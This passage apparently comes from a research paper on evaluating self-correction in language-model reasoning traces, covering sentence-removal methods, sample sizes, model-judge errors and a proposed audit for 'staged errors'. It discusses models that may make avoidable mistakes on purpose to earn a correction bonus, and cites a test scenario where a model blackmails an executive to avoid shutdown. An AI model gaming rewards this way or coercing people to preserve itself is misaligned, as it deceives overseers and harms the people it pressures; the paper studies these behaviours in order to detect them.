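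The wording of a correction can be a misleading guide to where a model recovered. In one example, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. Expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. The model pointed out the conflict between 19 and 20 about 30 sentences later, and explained the original mistake only in sentence 66. A search for explicit corrections would pick out sentence 66, but the change of method in sentence 13 had already made the right answer much more likely.

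Removing a sentence once may not remove its content. If the model makes the same correction two lines later, the original sentence will seem unimportant even when the correction was essential. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the removal each time similar content returned. They counted how many removals this took and measured the effect only in traces where the content never came back.

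One test used scenarios in which a model acting as an email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With single removals, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. With repeated removals, sentences that planned an action seemed more important, while those about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision. Repeated removal could introduce a bias when applied to corrections, however, because traces in which a model never corrects a mistake may already be going badly for other reasons.

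The source of the replacement text also affects the results. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of replacements that the model generated in context had no effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 24% to 28% of those handwritten or taken from other traces. The model's own replacements also changed its final decisions more. A researcher who replaces a correction with a handwritten sentence may therefore underestimate the correction's effect.

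*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives a reason to expect that many corrections have little effect on the final answer. It scored how much each step affected the final answer in eleven models, and more than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps on MATH had almost no effect. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. A correction with a low score may still be genuine, though, because the model might have had a second, independent way to reach the right answer.

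Applying this method to verified mistakes and their corrections would be a new test. In the theatre example, suppose the model answers 1,050 in 95% of endings that include the correction "17 × 24 = 408" and in 90% of endings with no correction at that point. The correction would then explain little of the model's success. If the second figure were 10%, the correction would clearly matter.

### An audit for staged errors

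None of these tests shows whether training has made mistakes more common. A model that stages an error may notice, locate and repair it perfectly, and the correcting sentence may change the answer. Detecting staging requires comparing the model with the same model trained on the same data without the improvement bonus. The audit has three checks, two of which are proposed here.

| Check | What it can reveal | Who has run it |
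|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy across training checkpoints, with and without the bonus | First attempts getting worse, or improving more slowly | Tang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues compared trained models; Abbasloo and Cheng compared rewards at matched steps |
| First-attempt mistakes on problems the model solves reliably when no revision is offered | Avoidable mistakes that the average hides | Proposal |
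| Error rates when the model is told that no second attempt follows | Mistakes that depend on a chance to correct them | Proposal |

The comparison run matters because first-answer accuracy normally rises during training. If it rises from 53% to 55% with the bonus and from 53% to 57% without it, the bonus may have added mistakes even though accuracy never fell. Abbasloo and Cheng found that first answers improved under every reward they tried, so they treated this check as a safeguard, not as evidence for their method. They compared versions at the same training step because choosing each version's best step would mix the effect of the reward with that of training time. First-answer accuracy was 71.0% with their full reward and 69.1% when they rewarded only the first answer. This gives no sign of staged mistakes, but the difference is only six of 327 questions, and they ran training only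 once for each reward.

The second check is for staged mistakes, meaning errors a model could have avoided but makes and then corrects. Average accuracy across all problems would hide them. Suppose a trained model solves a set of easy problems 99% of the time when it has one attempt, but only 90% of its first attempts are right when it can revise them. Lack of ability doesn't easily explain the extra mistakes. Researchers should choose the easy problems using one set of attempts and measure accuracy on another, because the model will do well on some problems by luck.

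For the third check, researchers could give the model the same prompt with one sentence changed, so that it expects either a revision or no second attempt. That sentence might make any model more careful, so the comparison run should receive it too. If e is the share of first attempts that are wrong, an estimate of staging is

(e with revision − e without)ᵦₒₙᵤₛ − (e with revision − e without)ₙₒ ᵦₒₙᵤₛ.

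For example, if the error rates are 12% and 4% after training with the bonus, and 6% and 5% after training without it, the estimate is 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points. This check would miss a model that has learned to make the mistake regardless of the prompt, but the first check could still catch it.

### Sample size

Good models make few mistakes, so collecting enough mistakes to study takes many attempts. A model that makes a mistake on 2% of problems needs about 5,000 attempts to produce 100 mistakes. If it corrects 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recovery rate still runs from about 50% to 70%.

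Generating more endings from each mistake helps less than it seems to, because endings that share a mistake tend to succeed or fail together. With m endings per mistake and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the total number of endings divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Kim and colleagues generated 32 continuations for each of 131 questions, or 4,192 per model at each cut point. If the correlation ρ between continuations of the same question were 0.3, these would carry about as much information as 407 independent ones. Collecting more mistakes is therefore usually better than generating more continuations of the same ones. Abbasloo and Cheng correctly calculated their confidence intervals from their 327 questions rather than the 2,616 answers to them.

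Tests of single sentences also need large samples. With 100 endings in each group and accuracy near 50%, the difference in accuracy is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Bogdan and colleagues' filter for different meanings leaves fewer endings in one group, so the estimate is even less certain.

### Errors by model judges

Most large studies use a language model to label corrections, and its mistakes can overwhelm a rare event. Suppose 60 of 1,000 traces contain a real correction, and a judge finds 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other traces. It will report 54 real corrections and 47 false ones, so almost half of its findings will be wrong. If people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged traces, researchers can estimate these two error rates and adjust the total:

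true share = (0.101 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 6%.

The adjustment corrects the count but does not identify which labels are wrong. Changes of strategy were about this rare in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, appearing in 6.3% of traces. Their judge agreed well with people, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but even a small rate of false alarms could account for a large share of the changes it counted.

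Judges are better at telling whether a model followed an error than whether it explicitly corrected one. In Jia and Mu's study, the original labels matched the human consensus 96% of the time on whether a model had followed a planted error to a wrong answer, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate explicit correction from silently ignoring the error. On the cases the researchers re-judged, stricter instructions raised agreement with people from 63% to 84%. A study should therefore test its judge's instructions against human labels before counting explicit corrections.

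Comparing grades from several judges can reveal an unreliable label, though the judges may share the same errors. Abbasloo and Cheng used three models to grade whether a revised solution contained genuine reasoning, without showing them the correct answer, the name of the model being graded or the type of case. The judges agreed fairly well (0.79, where 0 again means chance agreement), and a second panel of newer models gave similar grades. Abbasloo and Cheng still trust only the low grades, because a high grade could reflect good presentation instead of sound reasoning.

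Dividing the grading of recovery between two judges would help. One needs the reference solution to verify that a mistake occurred and that the repair is right. The other should label whether the model noticed and located the mistake without seeing the final answer, since knowing that a trace ended correctly could lead the judge to report a correction that isn't there.
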